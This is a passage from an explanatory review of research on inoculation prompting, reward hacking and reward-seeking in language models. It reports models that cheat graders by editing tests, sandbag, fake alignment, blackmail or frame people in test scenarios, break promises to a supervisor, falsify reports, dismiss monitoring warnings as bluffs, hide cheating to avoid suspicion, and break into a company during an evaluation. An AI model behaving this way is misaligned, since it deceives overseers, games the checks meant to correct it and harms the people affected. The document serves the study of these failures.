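| Qwen-2-7B | Code hard-codes the test result | Pass only the given test | Less cheating, more correct code |
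| Llama 3 8B | Restaurant reviews score higher if they mention ambiance | Reviews about ambiance score higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | The user's answer to a maths problem is always right | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse maths |
| Qwen-2-7B | Persuasive Reddit replies are also abusive | Write a mean reply | Less abuse with four of the five instructions tried |

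The most surprising result came from coding, where training with two of the four instructions made the model write correct programs more often than before, even though every training answer was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues think the model learned from these answers how to use Python syntax and follow a request, without making cheating a habit. Training with unrelated instructions, such as one forbidding the language C#, gave much worse results.

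The method can depend on the exact wording of the instruction. In the maths case, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training in the coding and Reddit cases. A developer also has to know what the unwanted behaviour is before writing an instruction that asks for it.

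### Training supplies the gap

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the behaviour less surprising. This could matter because the next-token loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, and the update pushes up that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p. Without an instruction, a model might give the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.01, so the loss is about 4.6 and 1 − p is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.95, both fall to about 0.05. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the update still pushes strongly towards capitals.

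Wichers and colleagues turn a similar idea into a simple model. They measure how strongly the untrained model shows a trait when it sees the instruction, and compare this with the level that training demands:

change without the instruction = k × (level training demands − level the instruction already elicits)

The left-hand side is the change in the trait, due to training, when the instruction is absent. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from prompts with the instruction to prompts without it. The model assumes that training succeeds completely under the training prompt.

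Suppose a model hard-codes 5% of its answers, every training answer is hard-coded, and k is 1. Ordinary finetuning raises the rate by 95 percentage points to 100%. If an instruction makes the untrained model hard-code 80% of the time, the gap between its answers and the training data is only 20 points, so the rate without the instruction ends at 25%. An instruction that elicits 100% leaves no gap, and the rate stays at 5%. An irrelevant instruction elicits the original 5%, so the rate still rises to 100%.

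A training instruction can also keep a model from learning traits the developer wants. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief responses with an instruction to be brief. The model learned almost as much playfulness as it did without the instruction, but hardly any brevity. When they trained it on playful, empathetic responses with an instruction to be playful, it failed to learn either trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced much of the empathy in the training responses, leaving the model less to learn.

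The researchers estimated k by measuring eight traits under four combinations of training responses and instructions. Across these 32 cases, k was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large changes. The formula also implies that the instructions that best elicit a behaviour before training should protect best against it. In four of the settings they checked, the correlation between how strongly an instruction elicited the behaviour and how well it protected against it ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

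However, no instruction made the untrained Qwen model cheat in the coding case. Inoculation should have done nothing there, according to the formula, but it worked. Wichers and colleagues suggest that their way of choosing instructions failed because this model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. That explains why the model didn't cheat beforehand, but not why it was protected afterwards. Closing the gap therefore can't be the whole mechanism.

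Tan and colleagues also showed that the effect can depend on earlier learning. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when its prompt said "You are Alice" and Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob too. The second stage used the same loss, answers and prompt in both cases, but its effect differed because the model had learned different things about Alice.

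### Reward hacking that spreads

Both papers trained models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. An instruction that permits cheating can therefore make it cheat more often during training, and the algorithm then rewards the cheating sooner. It isn't obvious that inoculation would still help.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which Jose and Stastny (2026) describe second-hand in *Shallow Beliefs*. The Anthropic team trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose graders could be cheated. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* adds that Anthropic uses these environments in production, and that the training also included synthetic documents. The models learned to cheat, then misbehaved in ways unrelated to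 passing coding tests. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

When the system prompt used in training described reward hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't develop the broader misbehaviour. This remedy, called inoculation, was the most reliable of those the team tried. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used it in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

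Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They made the test cases for 103 coding problems wrong, so that an honest solution couldn't pass. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The researchers then looked for misbehaviour in unrelated situations. In one, the model could blackmail someone to stop a system that would monitor its internal activity from being introduced. In another, the model worked as a trading assistant and could frame a human colleague to get the firm to expand the model's role. Models trained to cheat under the ordinary prompt became clearly more misaligned. Models whose prompt described reward hacking as "aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but they scored about as well on alignment as models that had never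 learned to cheat.

The experiment also included a version with the loopholes closed, and models trained on it neither cheated nor became more misaligned. The experiment therefore comes close to running both halves of the test proposed in the opening section. Changing what the grader rewarded affected whether the models learned to cheat, and changing only the prompt affected how far the misbehaviour spread. The reward had a large effect, but it didn't determine how the models behaved outside the coding tasks.

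The inoculated models can fairly be described as having learned to cheat when cheating is allowed, but the training objective didn't specify that limit. The grader scored responses only under the training prompt, so it would have given the same score to a model that learned to cheat everywhere.

Other teams have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) ran a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to Jose and Stastny, the replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, but didn't become broadly misaligned. So reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misbehaviour, even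 without inoculation.

Evidence is mixed on whether inoculation reduces the cheating itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used arithmetic puzzles that a model can also pass by tampering with the test file. Two Qwen models cheated almost every time while training with an inoculating instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found much weaker protection on coding tasks. After inoculation, the average rate of cheating was between 23.3% and 45.1%, depending on the system prompt used in testing. A model trained without inoculation cheated 49.8% of the time under its own training prompt. Africa and Holmes cite work by Wong and colleagues that also found only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

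### When the behaviour comes back

Inoculation can also leave misbehaviour that ordinary tests don't detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied inoculation and two other common remedies (mixing harmless examples into the training data and finetuning on harmless examples afterwards). All three reduced misbehaviour on standard tests, but when prompts contained certain cues, the models were as broadly misaligned as models trained without any of them.

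Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured how large this difference can be. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of bad advice, on subjects such as medicine and extreme sports, with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Without a system prompt, an average of 1.2% of the finetuned models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With the training instruction restored, the rate was 48.1%.

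Prompts that aren't obviously malicious can also have this effect, which makes it harder to guard against. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring back broad misalignment in an inoculated model that had trained on insecure code. Betley and colleagues had earlier prevented broad misalignment by having users ask for the insecure code for educational purposes. When Tan and colleagues tested models trained this way with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", some of the misalignment also returned, although the original model showed none under that prompt.

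Kwon and colleagues investigated why some prompts bring the suppressed behaviour back. They recorded the network's internal activity just before it began to answer and compared it with the average activity during inoculated training. Prompts that produced similar activity tended to bring the behaviour back. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between similarity and misalignment was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for a measure based only on the prompts' text. When the suppressed habit was writing in capitals, the correlation was 0.90 for internal activity and −0.24 for text.

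These results fit the idea that the model has learned to behave one way in situations it represents as training and another way elsewhere. But they are only correlations from two sizes of one model family. To show that the internal activity causes the behaviour to return, researchers would have to change the activity directly and see whether the behaviour changes.

Africa and Holmes mention a further doubt, raised by Riché and Warncke. If a model always sees the same prompt in training, it may associate everything it learns with that prompt, whatever the prompt says. Some of the benefit of inoculation would then come from removing a familiar prompt at test time. This can't explain the whole benefit, because the irrelevant instructions in both 2025 papers gave little protection. But a study that compares inoculation only with training without a prompt will probably overestimate how much the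 instruction's meaning contributes.

### Invented words

The practical drawback of an instruction in plain English is that any user can type it. Africa and Holmes replaced it with an invented token. They first gave the token a meaning by adjusting only the numbers that represent it, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then finetuned the model on bad examples labelled with the token and good examples with other prompts, and removed the token before use.

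In Africa and Holmes's extreme-sports experiment with a Qwen model, typing an English training label produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after a comparable form of inoculation, but 0.1% of the time after training with the invented token. Their method also worked for examples that game a scoring rule, but failed for abuse and for agreement with wrong answers. In two of the three models tested, an attacker with access to the weights could find strange prompts that restored much of the trait. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour from users without deleting it.

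In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents that gave an invented token a meaning. The token named a "quarantine" context in which AI systems may misbehave, though they behave normally elsewhere. The researchers then finetuned the model to give risky advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine. Without that prompt, one version gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved on 17% of broader tests, compared with 49% and 41% for a model not trained on the documents.

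The same system prompt didn't help a model that hadn't read the documents, which is further evidence that a fixed prompt alone isn't enough. However, ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well overall, prompts resembling the training prompt brought back some misbehaviour, and the benefit didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

Jose and Stastny had less success with documents. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, such as a link between cheating and bad character.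 This would fit O'Brien's result, since an invented token has no earlier associations. It would also mean that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

### Labels that describe the grader

In evaluation-conditioned training, the developer describes the grader, including its faults, in each training prompt instead of asking for bad behaviour. When the model is deployed, the prompt describes a better grader than any used in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports two deliberately small experiments with this method.

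The first experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on political articles written from progressive or conservative positions. Some models were trained with correct labels for each article's position, some with shuffled labels, and some with none. The researchers then asked the models for unbiased responses to questions from opposing sides. Models trained with correct labels were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The original model was even-handed 82.0% of the time, so correct labels offset only part of the damage from the biased training. A Claude model judged the responses and a related Claude model had written the training articles, so the judging may have favoured some answers.

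In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to decide whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The reward depended on a number s, which represented how easily the grader was swayed by agreement. Leaving aside two small adjustments, it worked like this:

| | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| Model disagrees | 0 | 1 |

In training, the reward for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, s, varied between 0.5 and 1.5, while correcting the answer earned 1. If the values of s are spread evenly over that range, agreeing also earns 1 on average, so a model that can't see s gains nothing on average by correcting users. A label giving the value of s provides information about the objective itself, and a model that sees it can earn more by correcting users whenever s is below 1.

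Harris and colleagues tested the models with a label of zero, which had never appeared in training. The labelled models accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for the unlabelled ones. Six of the nine labelled runs learned to use the label well, but the other three remained about as ready to agree as the original model. Even in the successful case, the benefit depends on the description in the prompt. When the researchers changed the label to describe a more easily swayed grader, the labelled models accepted more wrong answers. Training a model to do better work for a strict grader may therefore also teach it to do worse work when the prompt describes a lax one.

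## Whether trained models come to pursue the reward itself

Harris and colleagues included a description of the grader in each training prompt, and most of their models learned to use that description. Ordinary training prompts rarely contain one, but a capable model can often guess what the grader checks, and acting on a good guess raises its score. If training rewards this often enough, a model might come to do what it believes the grader rewards even when its users or developers want something else. That would count against Turner's prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. How much it would count depends on what "pursue" means.

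### Four kinds of behaviour

People use the term "reward hacking" for several kinds of behaviour. Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that sorts names, and it earns a reward when its code passes some unit tests.

- **Specification gaming.** The agent writes code that returns the exact list the test expects and sorts nothing.
- **Reward tampering.** The agent changes the program that records its score, so that the score is high whatever its code does.
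- **Reward-seeking.** The agent works out what the grader probably checks and acts on that. If it thinks the tests are thorough, it may well sort the names properly.
- **Valuing reward for its own sake.** The agent would rather have a high score and no working code than working code and no score, and it doesn't want the score as a means to anything else.

An agent can game a specification without knowing what a grader is, as the boat that circled the lagoon did. An agent that seeks reward can also go years without cheating if its graders are good.

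Turner separates specification gaming from what he calls reward optimisation, which includes tampering. He traces confusion between the two to a 2016 paper that used "reward hacking" for both. He thinks this is why many people took cheating by language models as a refutation of his 2022 essay, and he almost conceded the point himself. But the essay wasn't about specification gaming, which he thinks accounts for nearly all the cheating seen in language models.

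The distinction is sound, but Turner acknowledges that it makes his prediction hard to test, because the same action can have different motives. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating text about AI systems. It may also be pursuing reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

### Eight cases in 33,000

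The best-known experiment on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, beginning with flattery, then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

Turner points out that the researchers had nudged the model towards tampering and that the reward function was obviously broken. He argues that if the model still almost never tampered, it probably wasn't pursuing the reward signal. People who are more worried argue that even a few cases of tampering suggest that cheating can spread to the reward mechanism, because the model had practised only milder cheating.

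The number is consistent with both readings, and a 2024 model's rate is weak evidence of the rate in current models. The experiment is also weak evidence about reward-seeking. A model could care a great deal about its score and still leave the code alone because it expects to be caught or already scores well. Turner himself notes that the experiment tested only tampering, and that there were no experimental data on other kinds of reward optimisation.

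### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on reward-seeking. The paper is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception and related risks. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition covers graders used in training and evaluations, and monitors used after release.

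When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and a model that follows the grader behave identically, so neither watching them nor training them further with the same grader will tell them apart. But if both models came to believe that the grader rewards something else, only the one that follows the grader would change its behaviour.

Putting a statement about the grader in the prompt is a poor way to change a model's beliefs about its grader, because models often suspect a test. One model's answer looked loyal to users, but its stated reason for siding with them was that graders would reward it for doing so. Another model decided that the grader mentioned in the prompt was a trap.

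So the researchers trained the beliefs into models using synthetic documents, much as Hu and colleagues did in their experiment on reward hacking. The documents were blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers from a fictional world. Most of them concerned trivial choices in Python code, such as whether to build a list with a compact list comprehension or a for-loop. They described what graders reward and what people prefer, but never how AI models behave, so they gave a model no behaviour to imitate.

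Training a single belief into a model isn't enough either. A model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions might conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The researchers saw something like this in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

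The solution was to set the grader against somebody else, and to train two copies of the model with opposite beliefs.

| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards | Comprehensions | For-loops |
| What users prefer | For-loops | Comprehensions |

The researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap for a feature f, such as the use of comprehensions:

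grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f and the other party prefers the opposite − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite and the other party prefers f

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that follows users' preferences instead has a negative gap. A model with only a general tendency to use comprehensions has a gap of about zero, because that tendency raises both rates equally.

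The researchers usually report the gap in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a rate p, because percentages are awkward to average when some are near 0 or 100. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while the same nine-point rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by about 1.4.

Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about each party, in closely matched amounts of text. The researchers compared the grader with users, with OpenAI's leadership, and with a fictional EU law, the party they expected to matter least. They also ran the three comparisons without the grader, such as users against the EU law.

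### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. All four came from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

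The average gap rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones in all three comparisons that included the grader, and stayed flat or changed much less in the other three. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise to a supervisor. It was smaller on a set of ordinary programming exercises and a set that combined code with moral dilemmas, where some comparisons showed no clear increase. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often on those two sets.

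Later checkpoints might also just be better at learning from documents. The flat comparisons don't fully rule this out, because a model indifferent between users and EU law will show no gap however well it learns. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the rise.

In the earlier ten-task example, expected reward gained influence because it was active in every task. Something similar could happen to a habit that starts out very rare. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 0.1% of its attempts at a task, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Treat the tendency to think about the grader and the model's ordinary skill at the task as two logits, and update them in the direction that raises expected reward:

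- push towards thinking about the grader: 0.001 × 0.999 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.0002
- push towards ordinary skill: 0.999 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 0.24

Training improves ordinary skill at a task 1,200 times as fast as it strengthens the tendency to think about the grader. With a single task, the model therefore gets good at it, and thinking about the grader stops being an advantage. But if that tendency carries over to every task, while skill at one task doesn't help with another, each task strengthens the tendency slightly and the effects add up. With 1,200 tasks, the combined effect matches the effect of training on ordinary skill at any one task. If the model starts out thinking about the grader in 1% of attempts, 120 tasks are enough to match it.

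The calculation overstates the advantage of reward-seeking, because real skills also carry over between tasks. It still shows how a habit too rare to matter in one environment could grow in a large and varied training run, and why its starting frequency, which pretraining sets, makes such a difference.

### Promises to a supervisor

The researchers also tested honesty, because choices about quotation marks and for-loops have no moral importance. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model needed a file-editing tool to finish some code, and a supervisor would grant it the necessary rights only if it promised never to use that tool.

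| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to about 4.2 in log-odds. It was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

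The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. The large effect came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. One natural explanation is that the model already assumed that completing the task was what counted. Its honesty after reading that the grader rewards honesty isn't very reassuring either, because the leadership in those documents wanted the task completed, and the model was still following the grader against its developers.

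At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general. This makes each percentage hard to interpret on its own. The gap between the two copies is more reliable, because both read about honesty and their documents differed only in the roles of the grader and the leadership.

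### Models with known loyalties

To check their method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. But on the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average.

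The researchers attribute this to that version of the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training to please users had taken hold least well. This seems reasonable, but it means that a small gap in the grader's favour is weak evidence about whether a model aims to please the grader or users. Changes in the gap are more reliable evidence, since even in this case training the model to please users had moved the gap in their direction.

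A more independent check used versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both models had learned to alter the test files. The table shows their average grader gaps for comprehensions on short Python problems.

| Model | Before learning to cheat (points) | After learning to cheat (points) |
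|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

The documents never mentioned test files, so learning only the narrow trick of editing them would not obviously explain why gpt-oss-120b started writing comprehensions when it believed the grader rewards them. The result suggests that learning to cheat made the model more responsive to graders in general. Training could teach a list of narrow exceptions, like a robot that skips black socks, or a general habit of working out what the grader detects, and at least in this model it seems to have strengthened the general habit.

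The effect in Kimi was much smaller. This fits Redwood's separate impression that Kimi absorbed its training less deeply. The documents may also have affected Kimi less because they were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and Kimi comes from a different company.

These measurements share several weaknesses. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the rising trend comes from a single training run. The researchers also had to adjust the documents a lot to get reliable results, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. Most reported rates come from only one finetuned copy each. When the researchers repeated one setting five times, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

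### Reward as an end or as a means

The grader gap doesn't measure why a model follows its grader. One model might pursue high scores for their own sake, while another might pursue them only to avoid retraining, as in deceptive alignment. Both would show a large gap as long as a grader had power over them.

The difference matters for correcting a model. *11 open empirical problems in reward-seeking* lists as an open question whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. It describes the case that they are as strongest for models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later.

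In one toy test, a user asks for a random odd number, but the prompt also contains stray metadata describing a grader that rewards even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint reasons that it should output an even number and answers 4. Some people think only a model that wants reward for its own sake would do this so openly, because a model with longer-term plans would avoid revealing itself.

A researcher who studied these checkpoints disagrees. The model had received no safety training, so nothing had taught it that this behaviour might have bad consequences. In its reasoning, it often concluded that it wouldn't be caught, or that the developers secretly wanted it to use the hint. In another version of the test, the prompt included a warning that people would read the model's reasoning if it followed the hint. The model still sometimes followed it, and often dismissed the warning as a bluff in its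 reasoning. Open cheating is therefore weak evidence about motive in a model that doesn't expect cheating to have consequences.

### Metagaming before and after safety training

Because the four o3 checkpoints had no safety training, they may behave quite differently from the model people used. OpenAI studied the same training run in a March 2026 post on metagaming, which it defines as "reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms outside of the narrative of the scenario". For example, a model playing a compliance officer is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will check its answer.

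Metagaming differs from reward-seeking, because a model could think at length about its grader and then ignore it, or act on a belief about its grader without mentioning that belief.

During o3's capabilities training, metagaming increased on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. Some of it was explicit awareness of being in an alignment test, which rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on those tests. In one test, metagaming became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

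The increase also depended on incentives. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the model answered questions after learning that a score above a threshold would stop its deployment. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot over the training run, but there was no such increase when a score below the threshold would stop deployment instead.

Safety training affected different tests very differently:

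| Test | Metagaming before safety training | Metagaming in the released o3 | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a coding task that can't be done | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7%, then 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2%, then 0.7% |

The last row may show a success, but OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the other two rows, the habit survived safety training.

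Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with its coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures cover only reasoning that the models wrote out. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

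Anthropic has looked for unwritten thoughts in its models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.8, it found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is evidence that the representation influenced behaviour, although the changes were mostly in superficial habits of style and presentation. Anthropic also found that the representation was less active in deployment than in training.

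### Criticisms and replies

Critics of the metagaming research object that the concept depends on what the writer of a prompt intended. Somebody who sets a task may or may not want the model to think about how they will judge the result. The model has to infer this from the text alone, which already requires thinking outside the scenario. In one of OpenAI's transcripts, for example, the model had to say whether a benchmark question was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour, so it could hardly answer without thinking about oversight. A researcher who worked on the study replied that the concept is loose and could be improved, but that it describes something real in clearer cases, such as when a model decides not to cheat because somebody may be monitoring its actions.

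This criticism applies less to the grader gap, which compares what two copies do, so nobody has to decide which thoughts are legitimate.

A second objection is that models give people good help with open-ended questions about software design, even though this work has no grader. If models always tried to work out how a grader would score them, they would be almost useless for such work. One critic also argues that most of the annoying habits users notice are reflexes left over from training. For example, a model may keep using a flattering phrase even after correctly explaining why the phrase won't work on the user, whereas a model that flexibly pursued approval would stop using it.

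In reply, a researcher pointed out that other users often see models cheat on ordinary coding work. The critic didn't dispute this, and accepted that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants. The disagreement then narrowed to how often this happens and where. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, and say that a model might reason about graders in agentic tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat. On that definition, a model can give useful everyday help and still have a large grader gap.

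In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity evaluation, the kind of setting where reward-seeking seems most likely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to attack primarily to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys, which some commentators assumed was their aim.

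Another worry is that the documents about graders are implausible. OpenAI's leadership is unlikely to have a firm policy on quotation marks, so a model might give that preference little weight and follow the grader by default. This could inflate the gap at every checkpoint, but it doesn't readily explain why the gap grew, and the worry applies less to the documents about honesty.

A reader of the forum post on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works only because models haven't yet learned to distrust their training documents. Højmark and colleagues partly share this concern. They searched the transcripts and found no clear signs that a model doubted its new beliefs, but they are unsure whether the method will keep working. A more capable model might notice that somebody had altered its beliefs and hide the behaviour that would reveal its preferences.

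### Turner's two predictions

Turner predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously turn a system into a reward optimiser, and he has published criteria for two ways in which events could prove him wrong. The first requires a credible published result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does so more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
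- It learned this from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody told it to maximise reward or finetuned it on examples of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended solution to the task doesn't count.

The second requires such a result plus evidence that the system wasn't just acting out what it had read about misbehaving AI. Researchers could provide this evidence by repeating the result in a model trained on no text about AI, or by reliably removing the stereotype of misbehaving AI from a model and finding that the behaviour remains. A credible analysis that traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone would also count.

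None of the results above meets the first set of conditions. In the promise experiment, the late checkpoint broke its promise in order to finish the task, so when it believed that the grader rewards completion, it did not have to choose between the task and the reward. Writing comprehensions or for-loops did not require that choice either, because both produce working code. The request for an odd number comes closer, since answering 4 fails the user and satisfies the described grader, but the model made no attempt to change the reward.

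Redwood's two models learned through reinforcement learning to alter the files that decided their reward. That arguably meets the second and third conditions, but the published account reports no test of whether the models would leave a task unfinished to get a higher score. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive whoever checked the score, but a single case can't establish a reliable preference.

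The second prediction can fail only if the first does, so it also stands. But Turner's conditions are strict, and a model could be dangerous without meeting all of them. For example, a model that followed its graders against its developers' wishes in every task it received would not meet the third condition if it left the reward signal alone.

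## What this means for giving an AI system a goal

An engineer training a robot to keep an office clean has to decide what to work on first, and the choice depends on how the training objective shapes the robot's behaviour. If the objective specifies the robot's goal, the engineer should put most of the effort into the reward function. If reward only reinforces behaviour, the engineer should ask which habits each reward will build. If many goals fit the same reward, the range of offices used in training matters more. If training mostly brings out what the robot has already learned, that earlier learning matters more.

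### Checking a reward before training

Reward functions could be written much better. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, describes a check that needs no training. The designer picks two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way, then adds up the rewards for each to see whether the totals match that ranking. Knox's example compares a self-driving car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Suppose each stretch of progress earns 1 point and a crash loses 1. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while the parked car scores 0. Knox and his colleagues were able to apply this check to nine published reward functions for driving, and seven of them gave the crash the higher score.

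A reward function can pass this check and still favour a policy that crashes far too often. One published function for crossing junctions gives 1 point for reaching the other side and takes away 10 for a collision, with a small penalty for each time step. If we ignore the time penalty, crossing scores better on average than waiting forever whenever the chance of a collision is below 1 in 11. Knox converts such thresholds into kilometres per collision and compares them with the records of American drivers, including drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

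These checks find mistakes in what the formula rewards, so they are useful whichever view is right. But they can't show that a trained car will pursue what the corrected formula rewards.

### Rewarding a means to an end

Designers often reward a useful step as well as the result it leads to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use an example with three states to show how badly this can go. In office terms, the robot is always doing one of three things:

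- **Searching.** It looks for rubbish and has a 1% chance of finding some each minute. This earns 0.
- **Holding.** It carries the rubbish, which annoys people and costs 1 point a minute. It can keep holding the rubbish or go on to bin it.
- **Binning.** It spends a minute putting the rubbish in the bin, earns 100 points and goes back to searching.

A robot that bins everything spends an average of 100 minutes searching, one minute holding and one minute binning. It earns 99 points in 102 minutes, or 0.97 points a minute. Now suppose the designer gives 5 points a minute for holding rubbish, because the robot can't bin what it hasn't picked up.

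| What the robot does | Points per minute, intended reward | Points per minute, with 5 for holding |
|---|---|---|
| Bins every piece | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Holds the first piece forever | −1 | 5 |

The best policy under the new reward is the worst possible one under the intended reward. A mistake smaller than five points could have the same result. If ε is the chance of finding rubbish each minute and M is the reward for binning it, holding it forever is the best policy once that earns more than εM / (1 + ε) a minute. Here that threshold is about 0.99 points, less than 1% of the reward for binning. The rarer rubbish is, the lower the threshold.

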